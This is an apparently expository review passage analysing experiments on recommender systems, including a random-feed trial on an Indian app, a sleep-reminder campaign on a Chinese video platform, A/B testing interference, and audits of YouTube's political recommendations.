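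Some of the advantage of graphics may come from a mismatch between the display and the rating scale. A follow-up experiment varied both. Ratings given after raised and lowered predictions differed by an average of 0.75 stars when people saw the prediction and gave their rating in the same format, and by 0.52 stars when the formats differed. Graphical displays had no clear advantage of their own in this experiment.

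Netflix made a similar change when it moved to a "percent match" prediction and a thumbs rating. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes the current prompt, which offers one thumb down, one up or two up. Adomavicius and colleagues suggest studying such designs in further tests. Hiding the prediction on the page where people rate items would probably not be enough, because in the sitcom experiment a number people had seen at least 20 minutes earlier still influenced their answers.

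## An Indian platform that replaced personalised feeds with random posts

Many of the simulations described so far compare a personalised feed with random recommendations. Few platforms would try random recommendations on real users, because they reduce engagement. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment in which an Indian app replaced users' personalised feeds with random posts.

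Kalra calls the app TipTop, a pseudonym. It has about 200 million users, resembles TikTok, and grew quickly after India banned TikTok in 2020. Users scroll through images, videos and text, much of it good-morning greetings and devotional posts, and forward what they like to friends on WhatsApp. They rarely follow one another, so follows hardly affect the feed. Turning off personalisation therefore removes much more of the tailoring on TipTop than switching to a chronological feed does on Twitter.

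### How the feed became random

In February 2023, TipTop randomly assigned 2 million users to the new feed and 6 million to a control group that kept the ordinary one. The users had accepted such tests in the terms of service but didn't know they were in one. The experiment ran until the end of the year, but the results on viewing and sharing cover only the first month and 231,814 Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022.

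TipTop ranks posts with a form of matrix factorisation, which gives each user an embedding. Every day, the system replaced each treated user's embedding with random numbers close to the control group's average embedding. If Ana were in the treated group, her feed might lean slightly towards devotional posts on Monday and towards jokes on Tuesday, and nothing she clicked would affect Wednesday's. Over a month, the mix would resemble what the system would choose for an average user.

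Treated users' posts weren't personalised, but users didn't all see the same ones, and the posts weren't drawn evenly from the whole catalogue. An even draw was the original plan, described in *Algorithmic Drivers of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023). The feeds weren't lists of the most popular posts either, since their posts had less than half as many views as those in the control group's feeds.

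### What counted as toxic

Kalra focused on toxic posts, especially those attacking India's Muslim minority. Perspective, a Google tool, scored the text of each post from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to drive people out of a discussion, and Kalra counted posts scoring above 0.2 as toxic. This is a loose test that includes, for example, a post mocking politicians as thieves of coal, fodder and land, which scored 0.36. The 2023 plan had specified a cut-off of 0.3, which matched human raters' labels better overall, but Kalra chose 0.2 because it missed fewer hateful posts.

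The results depend on the toxicity cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.2 or 0.3, toxic posts made up a smaller share of the posts viewed by treated users than by control users, but with 0.4 they made up a slightly larger share. The headline figures therefore apply better to mildly abusive posts than to the worst ones.

### Fewer toxic shares, but a higher sharing rate

The table shows averages per user for the first month. The two rates are calculated from the group averages.

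| | Personalised feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the app | 7.1 | 4.6 | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic posts as a proportion of views | 7.6% | 6.5% | −14% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post once seen | 2.5% | 2.8% | +10% |

People evidently valued the personalised feed, although the estimate for time spent is imprecise and consistent with a true fall of about 20% to 50%. Conversely, in a randomised trial on an English-learning app for Indian children, *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* found that adding personalised recommendations to one section raised engagement there by 60%.

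Treated users shared 20% fewer toxic posts in total, even though they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. They saw 27% fewer of these posts and shared them at a 10% higher rate, and 0.73 × 1.10 is about 0.80. Kalra reports the rise in the rate as 18%, but that figure averages each user's own ratio, so someone who saw two toxic posts counts as much as someone who saw a hundred. It fairly describes the typical change per person, but multiplying it by the fall in views would not give the right total.

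By contrast, treated users shared only 5.9% of the non-toxic posts they saw, compared with 7.9% for control users. A random feed made people less willing to share ordinary posts, presumably because fewer suited their tastes, but not less willing to share toxic ones.

Kalra's CV of April 2026 still lists the study as a working paper, under the new title *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behavior*. The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of a February 2026 talk, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, repeats the 27% fall in toxic views and attributes it mainly to reduced use of the app by people interested in such posts. The 2025 figures don't quite support "mainly". Treated users viewed 14% fewer posts, and the toxic proportion of those posts also fell by 14%, so the two declines contributed about equally.

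### Opposite effects on heavy and light viewers

An average feed is less toxic than what some users are used to and more toxic than what others are used to. Kalra divided users into five groups by how toxic their feeds had been in December. The table compares the groups with the least and most toxic feeds. The sharing rate is again calculated from group averages.

| | Lightest fifth, personalised | Lightest fifth, random | Heaviest fifth, personalised | Heaviest fifth, random |
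|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 227 | 228 | 329 | 252 |
| Hours on the app | 4.6 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| Toxic posts viewed | 9.6 | 12.9 | 37.6 | 19.0 |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post once seen | 3.4% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 2.5% |

The heaviest viewers saw half as many toxic posts as before and shared a third fewer. The lightest viewers saw a third more toxic posts and shared about the same number. Kalra emphasises that the heaviest viewers withdrew most from the app. The number of posts viewed supports this, as it fell by 23% for the heaviest viewers and did not fall for the lightest. The difference is less clear for time spent on the app, which fell by 28% for the heaviest viewers and 25% for the lightest.

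With the random feed, toxic posts still made up a somewhat larger proportion of what the heaviest viewers saw than of what the other group saw (7.8% compared with 6.1%, averaging over users), although the gap was less than a third of its size in the control group. A feed unrelated to taste should have eliminated the gap. Some of it may have remained because users closed the app or scrolled on at different points, or because the replacement left some tailoring in place.

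### Did people seek out what the feed withheld?

Kalra interprets the higher sharing rate as a sign that users look for content that suits them even when the feed stops supplying it. The evidence for active searching on the app is weak. Treated users used the search box about 15% more per post viewed, but heavy viewers' searches did not increase detectably more than light viewers'. Posts found by searching made up only 0.01% of views and 0.004% of shares, far too few to explain the higher sharing rate.

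Habit would produce the same pattern even if users weren't searching for toxic posts. Suppose Ben forwards one angry political post a week to a WhatsApp group. If his feed shows him ten such posts a week, he shares 10% of them, and if it shows him five, he shares 20%. His sharing rate doubles, though he makes no more effort and his preferences haven't changed. The lightest viewers also fit this explanation, because they saw more toxic posts but shared the same number, which lowered their sharing rate.

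Some users may have turned to other apps for toxic posts. In a follow-up survey of 8,387 users, treated users who had been heavy viewers of toxic posts reported spending more time on other video apps than similar users in the control group. Lighter viewers reported no such increase. The difference among heavy viewers was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and the survey didn't measure what people saw on those apps. If they found similar posts there, their total exposure fell by less than TipTop recorded.

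### No measurable change in political attitudes

The same survey asked users for their political views on a wealth tax, affirmative action and redistribution to people from other social groups. Interviewers phoned users from January 2024, after the experiment had ended, and about 40% responded. Kalra found no difference between treated and control users and could rule out effects as small as 5 percentage points. In the November 2024 version of the paper, which described 5 million users instead of 8 million, Kalra made the less cautious claim of ruling out a change of just one point in an index of progressive views.

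This is better evidence about lasting attitudes than the sharing data, because by then treated users had spent almost eleven months with the random feed. But the reported answers concern economic policy and support for disadvantaged groups, and don't directly measure hostility towards Muslims, the attitude the toxic posts seem most likely to affect. An effect could also have faded before the interview.

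### A model with fixed tastes

To estimate how much the feed influences sharing, Kalra built a model in which each user has a fixed taste p, the proportion of toxic posts they would share if they followed only their own preferences. The feed has a toxic proportion q. Users also want to fit in, and they treat the feed as a guide to what people like them find acceptable. The toxic proportion of what they share is then

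s = qᶿ · p¹⁻ᶿ,

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the influence of the feed. The further q is from p in either direction, the fewer posts people view. A platform that wants as many views as possible therefore sets q equal to p, and a user's ordinary feed reveals their taste.

Suppose Ben's taste for toxic posts is 10% and the random feed cuts them from 10% to 5% of what he sees. Toxic posts would still make up 10% of his shares if θ were 0, and 5% if θ were 1. Kalra's estimate of θ, 0.16, gives about 9%.

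Kalra estimates θ from how much each treated user's feed changed, because the new feeds were all about equally toxic. If feeds influence sharing, the toxic proportion of shares should fall most among people whose December feeds were most toxic. It did, but only slightly. After correcting for noise in the measure of exposure, each extra percentage point of toxicity in the December feed was associated with an extra fall of 0.16 points in the toxic proportion of shares, with a margin of error from about 0.04 to 0.27. Kalra restates this as a 0.16% cut in toxic sharing for each 1% cut in exposure.

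In the experiment, a 27% fall in toxic views came with a 20% fall in toxic shares, or about 0.7% for each 1%. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.16. The 20% is a fall in the number of toxic posts shared, and treated users shared fewer posts of every kind. The 0.16 concerns the toxic proportion of a person's shares, which can change even if the number of toxic posts doesn't. Among the lightest viewers, for example, that proportion rose from 1.0% to 1.2%, mostly because they shared fewer other posts.

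Restating percentage points as percentages also requires feeds and shares to be about equally toxic. They nearly were for control users in December, when toxic posts averaged 2.7% of views and 2.2% of shares. But the averages for the month of the experiment are 7.4% and 1.5%. With those figures, a fall of 0.16 points in toxic shares for each point fall in toxic views would mean a fall of roughly 0.75% for each 1%. Either the control group's feeds changed a lot in two months or Kalra calculated the two sets of figures differently.

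A large change would violate the model's assumption that behaviour stays steady unless somebody intervenes. Kalra tested this assumption by checking whether control users' toxic sharing in December predicted their sharing during the experiment. A perfectly steady system would give a coefficient of 1. The estimates were 0.11 without a correction for noise and 0.29 or 0.82 with one, depending on the method. Kalra relies on the 0.82, which is only just compatible with 1. The data could therefore plausibly mean that the feed has little influence, but 0.16 is an imprecise estimate of that influence.

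Kalra also used the model to simulate feeds that are only partly random. With 60% random posts, heavy viewers shared fewer toxic posts mainly because a smaller proportion of what they shared was toxic. With 80% or more, they shared fewer mainly because they used the app less. A more selective change may avoid this trade-off. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with an algorithm that demoted very frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic, and promoted constructive dialogue. The algorithm reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

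### Are tastes largely fixed?

Kalra concludes that online behaviour is "largely immalleable" and depends mainly on the tastes people already have. The model cannot establish this, because it assumes that p never changes. Any effect of the feed therefore appears in the model as a wish to fit in, even if people's tastes have changed. A low θ means that the mix of posts people share changed little under a new feed, and is not a separate measurement of their tastes.

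The change in exposure was also small. Even the heaviest viewers saw only about 19 fewer toxic posts in a month. The average control user spent seven hours on TipTop that month, while Kalra cites an average of 142 minutes a day on social media in India, or about 71 hours a month. So the experiment affected perhaps a tenth of a typical user's time on social media, and the people whose feeds changed most responded by viewing less on TipTop.

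The users' history also matters, because by December 2022 they had already shaped their feeds, and perhaps been shaped by them, for months or years. If the personalised feed had created a taste for toxic posts, a month of random posts might not undo it. In the models of Jiang and colleagues, where clicks reinforce interest, random selection slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. Under the affinity-driven update, random posts spread evenly in all directions have no average effect on the direction of a user's tastes. The mere exposure rule predicts a move towards the average post, so the TipTop results are evidence against a fast version of that rule but little evidence for or against the other two.

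Removing personalisation may not reverse the effects of introducing it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching the algorithm on shifted political opinions, whereas earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no such effect.

The best support for Kalra's view comes from the users who had previously viewed the fewest toxic posts. The random feed showed them a third more toxic posts, and they viewed as many posts in total as before, so reduced use of the app can't have masked an effect. They still didn't share noticeably more toxic posts, and the margin of error excludes a rise of more than about 13%. But each of them was shown only three or four more toxic posts. TipTop kept the feeds random for almost ten more months, and Kalra plans to analyse the platform's records from that period.

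## A sleep reminder campaign that retrained a short-video feed

A sleep reminder campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms gave the recommender extra data to learn from, and the effects outlasted the campaign. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) followed 200,000 users during the campaign and for eight weeks afterwards.

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day in an endless feed and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform presented this as an effort to reduce unhealthy late-night use.

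### One extra video

The platform ranks videos by a score based on the user's embedding, the video's features and circumstances such as the time of day. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder videos for a randomly chosen 10% of its registered users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear without guaranteeing it, and it stopped once the user had received one. Each of these users therefore got at most one boosted video in eight days, out of roughly 3,200 recommendations.

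Luo and colleagues sampled 100,000 users from the treated group and 100,000 from the rest as a control group, all active on the first day. During the campaign, 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The table shows how much more time the treated group spent on the app than the control group.

| Time spent | Campaign week | First week after | Eighth week after |
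|---|---|---|---|
| On the app between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +6.9% | +3.6% |
| On the app at any time | +2.18% | +0.9% | No clear difference |
| Playing short videos | +2.71% | +1.2% | No clear difference |
| Watching live streams | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The campaign was meant to get people to bed, but it increased their late-night use, and the increase was statistically significant in all eight later weeks. The evidence on total use is weaker. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level in three of them.

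These figures average over the whole treated group, most of whom never received a reminder. To estimate the effect on users who received one because of the boost, Luo and colleagues in effect divide the group difference by the 16-point difference in exposure. This gives a rise in late-night use equal to 93% of the average user's late-night use. That average is low partly because about a third of the sample never opened the app at night during the campaign. Compared with the average among those who did, the same rise is about 60%, and less if the boost mostly reached heavy night-time users. That is still a very large effect for one short video.

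The reminder may have worked as intended for a few people. Among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treated group, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

### The inaction zone

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to the correction of an error in the recommender, which had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content. In their account, the system showed these users little of it and so received few reactions that could reveal the error. The boost forced the system to explore, users responded well, and those responses changed their embeddings. After the campaign, the system used the new embeddings to choose a feed that suited them better.

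Their formal model adds a threshold. Let θ be the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best, and m the system's estimate of θ, which is also the share it puts in the feed. New responses would move the estimate to

m + ω(θ − m),

where ω is between 0 and 1 and grows with how informative the responses are. Changing the policy has a cost, so the platform changes it only if the estimate would move by more than some amount Δ. Smaller moves fall in what the paper calls the inaction zone, where the system keeps its old policy even though that policy is wrong.

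Suppose celebrity videos should make up 10% of Ana's feed, but the system's estimate is 2%, and Δ is 2 percentage points. If ordinary use gives ω = 0.1, the estimate would move by 0.8 points, which is less than Δ, so nothing changes. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 4 points, and the share rises to 6% and stays there after the boost ends.

The model shows how a temporary change could have a lasting effect, but its threshold is an assumption. Luo and colleagues say that the cost of updating isn't a literal engineering cost and that nobody can directly observe Δ on the platform. They also had no access to the embeddings, so they inferred the central step of the explanation from later behaviour.

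The platform also had plenty of data on celebrity content. Control users' feeds contained about eight celebrity videos a day, of which they played three. Even among the fifth of users who had been shown the least celebrity content, it made up about three in every 400 videos. It's hard to see why one more video would reveal what several a day had not. Perhaps the reminder featured a celebrity the system had never shown that user, or the first response led to a run of similar videos that supplied much more evidence. The published results can't confirm either possibility.

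### What changed in the feed

If the recommender had learned from the campaign, the mix of videos should have changed and stayed changed. Luo and colleagues checked 38 categories, and the table shows how six of them changed relative to the control group. The last column covers the conversion rate, the proportion of recommended videos that users played.

| Category | Share of control group's feed | Change in share, campaign week | Change in share, next eight weeks | Change in conversion rate, next eight weeks |
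|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.9% | +3.9% | +3.9% | +1.4% |
| Anime | 3.2% | +2.2% | +2.5% | +0.9% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.0% | +1.5% | +0.6% | +0.8% |
| Civic news | 4.9% | −1.1% | −0.9% | +0.5% |
| Cars | 2.3% | −1.5% | −1.8% | +0.3% |
| Books | 1.3% | −2.4% | −2.4% | +0.6% |

The researchers also scored each category by how often it had appeared, before the experiment, in the feeds of users who liked celebrity content. Categories with higher scores gained more (p < 0.001). A recommender might produce this pattern if it treated a response to a celebrity clip as a sign that the user would like what other celebrity fans like.

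But celebrity entertainment, the category that the campaign promoted, gained little, and much less than games did. Its 0.6% increase on eight videos a day is one extra video every three weeks. If the whole increase went to the 16% of users the boost reached, each got about two extra celebrity videos a week.

A simpler explanation might be the time of day, which the ranking takes into account, because treated users spent more time on the app at night. If night-time feeds contain more games and anime and less news, the average mix would change even if no embedding did. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour of the day would test this. The small changes in individual categories are also less certain than they look, because the analysis counts each user's days as separate observations, and one person's feeds tend to be similar from day to day.

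Conversion rates rose in nearly every category, with no clear link to the celebrity score (p = 0.23). This is some evidence against the explanation that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrities, which should have made people more willing to watch celebrity videos and related content in particular. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. But people would also have played more of everything if they had become more absorbed in the app generally. Time spent on live streams did not change, which counts against that possibility only if greater attachment to the app would have extended to live streams.

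### Users with moderate exposure

If this explanation is right, the campaign should also have had the largest effect where the system had the most to learn. Luo and colleagues divided users into five groups by the share of celebrity videos in their feeds in the week before the campaign, and measured how much that share changed during the campaign.

| Earlier exposure to celebrity videos | Relative change in their share of the feed |
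|---|---|
| Highest fifth | −0.05% |
| Second | +1.13% |
| Third | +1.71% |
| Fourth | +0.62% |
| Lowest fifth | +0.62% |

The changes were largest among users with moderate exposure. According to the paper, the system already had strong evidence that the top group liked celebrity videos and that the bottom groups didn't, but it had only inconclusive signs of interest from the middle groups.

The data barely support this pattern. The increase in both the second and third groups was about one extra celebrity video in every 3,700 recommended. None of the four lower groups had a statistically significant difference from the top group. When the researchers looked only at the first 20 videos of each day, the estimates for the middle groups halved and those for the two lowest groups turned slightly negative.

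The prediction is also less firm than it sounds, because the inaction zone could account for either a large or a small effect among the people who see the least celebrity content. If the system fails to correct itself because it shows too little of that content, its error should last longest for those people, which would fit a large effect. Luo and colleagues can explain a small effect by supposing that the system's estimate for those groups was correct or highly certain.

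### Could the control group have changed too?

The recommender trains on all users' behaviour together. If treated users' responses altered the embeddings of the reminder videos, or made those videos more popular, the control group's feeds could also have changed. Luo and colleagues argue that this effect was probably small because only 10% of users were treated and the boost affected at most one of the 400 videos a treated user received in a day. The system also updates in batches, and each person's embedding depends mainly on their own history.

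These arguments rest on the study's design, and the paper doesn't test them, for example by comparing regions with different proportions of treated users. Its checks on users who were never active at night show that the boost worked only in the intended hours, but they can't detect a change that reached both groups through shared training data. Luo and colleagues expect any such spillover to make the two groups more alike, which would make the measured effects too small. That is plausible, since both groups would have received more of the same content.

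*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) documents this kind of spillover in a large field experiment, and Li, Wang and Wang (2025) describe the result in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. A platform recommended more recent content to its treated users, and control users began to consume more recent content too, although their algorithm hadn't changed. The platform assigned whole countries to one group or the other to limit friends' influence on one another.

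### Did the campaign find a taste or create one?

Luo and colleagues interpret the result as preference discovery, meaning that users already had a taste the system had missed. The campaign, or the altered feed that followed it, may instead have given people a new taste. Their model can't test which explanation is right because it treats θ as fixed.

The small amount of exposure favours discovery as the explanation. Even if mere exposure makes people like what is familiar, a single clip should have little effect on their tastes. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which each exposure that drew attention to a product's unfamiliarity raised its rating by only 0.03 points. The gains in games and anime also suggest that the clip didn't create the taste, because the campaign didn't promote either.

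The fading of the effect is harder to explain if the system had discovered a lasting taste, because it should then have kept serving it. The gain in celebrity content fell by more than half after the campaign, and by the eighth week the rise in late-night use was about a quarter of its original size. Users may have developed a weak new taste that faded. The system may also have learned something correct and gradually lost it among newer data, or the control group may have slowly caught up.

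Both processes could also have happened in turn, with the system first detecting a mild interest in games during the campaign and then strengthening it with two months of extra gaming videos. The higher conversion rates are consistent with either explanation, since people play more of the videos they see when the recommendations are better and when they have come to like the content more.

Users may also have been learning about their own tastes. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, true tastes never change, but an unexpectedly enjoyable experience can change how much a person expects to enjoy other things, even ones linked to it only through a chain of past combinations. Under certain conditions, when the person cannot easily tell what caused the enjoyment, those expectations rise. Someone pleasantly surprised by a celebrity clip might then expect to enjoy gaming videos more. So a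 change that spreads to related categories does not prove that only the recommender learned.

Habit is another possible explanation, and it doesn't require any change in people's taste for particular content. If the reminder clips kept people up for a few nights, some of them may have got used to staying up. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults that paid some of them to cut their social media use. They used it 56 minutes less a day during the three paid weeks and 12 minutes less six weeks after the payments stopped, so about a fifth of the effect remained. In the Chinese experiment, about a third of the rise in late-night use remained after six weeks.

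Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because habit should repeat people's old viewing patterns, not reshape the feed across 38 categories. This objection is fair if the feed changed at every hour, but a habit of late-night viewing could shift the daily average towards whatever the app shows at night.

Two additions to the experiment would distinguish between these explanations. The platform could exclude some treated users' campaign-week behaviour from the training data and see whether their use still stayed high. Some weeks later, it could also show treated and control users the same few randomly chosen celebrity videos, and ask how much they expected to enjoy each one and how much they did. Aridor and colleagues asked similar questions about films people hadn't yet seen. The table gives the simplest predictions for treated users.

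| Explanation | Use after the campaign if the system ignores that week's data | Expected enjoyment of the same videos | Actual enjoyment of the same videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system discovered an existing taste | Returns to normal | Same as control group | Same as control group |
| Users discovered their own taste | Stays higher | Higher | Same as control group |
| Exposure created a taste | Stays higher | Higher | Higher |
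| Late-night use became a habit | Stays higher | Same as control group | Same as control group |

A survey before the campaign would show whether the users who responded most already liked celebrity videos. The platform would also have to keep reactions to the test videos out of the training data, or the test would retrain the feed, as the campaign did.

### What follows for ordinary A/B tests

An A/B test gives two randomly chosen groups different versions of a service and compares the results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. The experts thought short-term gains rarely became long-term losses, or the reverse. At Netflix, for instance, decisions based on two weeks of data would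 have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests.

The sleep campaign fits that rule, because the unwanted rise in late-night use appeared in the first week and did not later turn into a drop. A short test that measured late-night use, and not just how many people saw a reminder, would have caught the rise but missed what happened after the boost ended.

Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the exceptions. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in a comparison group after three months.

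If the explanation by Luo and colleagues is right, ending a treatment doesn't return the system to its earlier state, because users' responses remain in the training data. A holiday promotion or a public health message can keep affecting the feed long after it ends. Users may also carry the effects of one test into the next. Random assignment spreads these effects evenly between the new groups, but the platform is still testing on people whose feeds an earlier test has altered. It could limit this by labelling the data from each campaign and training a version of the model without that data.

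Shared training data cause a different problem when a company compares two algorithms that learn. A greedy algorithm, which always recommends whatever has done best so far, can get stuck on an inferior choice when it runs alone. In a test, it can learn from the other algorithm's exploration without bearing the losses from exploring. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm can then win the test even though the platform would do worse by adopting it. They suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more users. If overall performance falls as its share grows, the test probably favored the wrong algorithm.

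Giving each group its own training data removes the interference, but leaves less data for each model and costs more to run. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes a compromise that uses a model to estimate how likely each data point is to come from either group, then weights the training data accordingly.

A small test can also miss effects that appear only after a full launch. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a new thumbnail format that had no significant effect in tests but a positive one after launch, perhaps because creators had by then redesigned their images to suit it. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) addresses a related problem by dividing the videos as well as the users, so that 5% of users explore 5% of the videos. A small test can then measure how exploration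 changes the supply of videos that find an audience.

Companies already estimate how the effect of a change grows or fades with exposure. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) compares users who have had the new version for several days with users on their first day, and calls the difference "user learning". On a personalised feed, the recommender has also had several more days to learn about the first group, so the difference combines changes in the users with changes in the system's estimate of them. A longer test of the same design would not separate the two.

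## YouTube: recommendations, viewing and political attitudes

The charge that YouTube radicalises people rests on two claims about feedback loops. The filter bubble claim, which the activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011, is that personalised systems show people content like what they already consume and hide other views. The rabbit hole claim adds that the content becomes more extreme as people follow the recommendations. In a 2018 New York Times article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described YouTube recommending white supremacist rants after videos of Donald Trump's rallies, and videos about ultramarathons after videos about jogging. She suggested that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

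Both claims hold only if YouTube recommends slanted or extreme videos, people watch them because of the recommendation, and watching them changes what people think. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but the experiments that best separate the recommender's influence from people's own choices came after 2019. YouTube changed the system that year and said the changes cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Nobody outside the company can rerun those experiments on the older version, so they don't settle whether Tufekci was right about it.

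### What YouTube offers a partisan viewer

In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets, automated browsers that behave like users. Each watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds each. The first video on the homepage then came from the same category 58% of the time for very left sock puppets and 66% of the time for very right ones. However, 16% of the first recommendations to very left sock puppets were right or very right.

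The sock puppets then followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the very right sock puppets saw the average slant of the very right videos they watched rise from 0.77 to 0.79. The change on the left was similarly small. This average covers only videos already in the most extreme category, which starts at 0.6, so it had little room to rise. The share of recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels also grew as the sock puppets watched more videos. It never exceeded 2.5%, but about a third of the sock puppets encountered such a channel at least once.

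This is evidence of a partial filter bubble and a very shallow rabbit hole. It doesn't show whether a person with the same history would have watched milder or more extreme videos without the recommendations.

### Bots that copy a real viewer

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed a comparison for this purpose. They took the viewing histories of 125 Americans from a panel run by Nielsen, an audience measurement company, and used four bots for each history:

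1. All four bots watch the same 60 videos that the real person watched, in the same order. YouTube then has the same record for each.
2. One bot, the control, goes on to the next 60 videos that the person actually watched. The other three pick their next 60 by rule. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, another takes a random video from the sidebar, and the third takes a random video from the homepage.

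The researchers deliberately chose 93 people with far-right histories, a type that made up only about 1% of the histories in their sample. On average, all three rule-following bots watched less partisan videos than the control. The difference was small for people who mostly watched centrist content and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. The difference stayed steady over the 60 videos. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

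The bots also help explain an earlier finding that people who watch several far-right videos in a row go on to watch more of them. After such a run, real people's viewing was more partisan than that of bots with the same run in their watch histories. The run therefore seems to reflect a change in what the person wants to watch rather than an overreaction by the recommender.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations moderate what people watch, if they have any effect at all. This fits viewers who let the recommender choose for them, but most people don't. A viewer who picks the most partisan video from every list could end up with a more partisan mix of videos than the study's bots, which followed recommendations automatically, and perhaps a more partisan mix than they could have found alone.

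The control bot's history serves as the baseline for the person's own preferences, but the person built up that history while YouTube was recommending videos to them. If years of recommendations had moved someone to the far right, the control would still look more partisan than the other bots. The experiment therefore shows that the recommender wasn't moving these viewers further toward the extremes at the time, but it doesn't show how their preferences formed.

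However, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which a personalised ranking that rewarded engagement polarised its audience and increased the consumption of ideologically extreme content, compared with a neutral ranking. The experiment tested personalisation and engagement rewards together, so either could be responsible. It used a purpose-built ranking, whereas the bots used YouTube itself.

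The bots' results apply to desktop viewing. Jiang, Arya and colleagues (2026) note in *Long Story Short* that earlier audits of polarisation focused on long videos and that Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed, remained understudied.

### How long an old taste affects the list

The same team measured how recommendations change when a viewer's tastes shift. A bot watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly centrist content. The "forgetting time" is the number of videos the bot watches after the switch before its recommendations look like those of a moderate with no far-right past.

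The sidebar and homepage recommendations both became neutral on average about 30 videos after the bot switched, but a few far-right videos still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the bot had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar changed just as quickly and the homepage more slowly.

In the model by Rossi and colleagues, early clicks can leave a reader on one side permanently. YouTube's sidebar doesn't seem to do this to people who change what they watch. But the bots switched completely and never went back to their old videos. A person trying to give up far-right videos would still see them in the sidebar for most of those 30 videos and would have to ignore them every time. The bots also did months of viewing in two or three days, and the system might respond differently to a slower change.

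### Adding news to the record

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tested both directions of the feedback loop between recommendations and viewing. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users in the United States for four weeks and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. All participants installed a browser extension that recorded what YouTube recommended and what they watched.

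In the second and third weeks, the extension altered the watch history of one randomly chosen group by playing a news video in a background tab every ten minutes. The videos came from reliable outlets on the left, centre and right. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group received neither. The banner had no detectable effect. The table shows the share of news in the first group's recommendations and viewing.

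| | Week 1 | Weeks 2 and 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News as a share of recommendations | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| News as a share of videos watched | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

During the two treatment weeks, this group watched about one more news video per active day than the control group. In the final week, after the extension had stopped playing videos, the difference was 0.25 videos per active day.

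The drop in viewing is odd because the share of news in the recommendations was still rising. Yu and colleagues point out that for most participants the last week fell over Christmas or New Year. The viewing record may also have included some background videos, which would inflate the figure only while the extension was running. The smaller difference in the final week does not have that problem, so it is safer evidence that recommendations change what people watch.

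The researchers then used each day's figures to predict the next day's. When the share of news in recommendations rose by 1 percentage point, its share in viewing rose by 0.16 points the next day. When the share in viewing rose by 1 point, the share in recommendations rose by only 0.02 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that recommendations affect viewing more than viewing affects recommendations, and they call the two effects a reinforcing loop.

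With these numbers, the reinforcement is very weak. If news recommendations to a user rose by 10 points, the user's news viewing would rise by 1.6 points the next day, which would add 0.03 points to their news recommendations the day after. The lasting rise in recommendations is probably due more to two weeks of background videos than to users' own responses.

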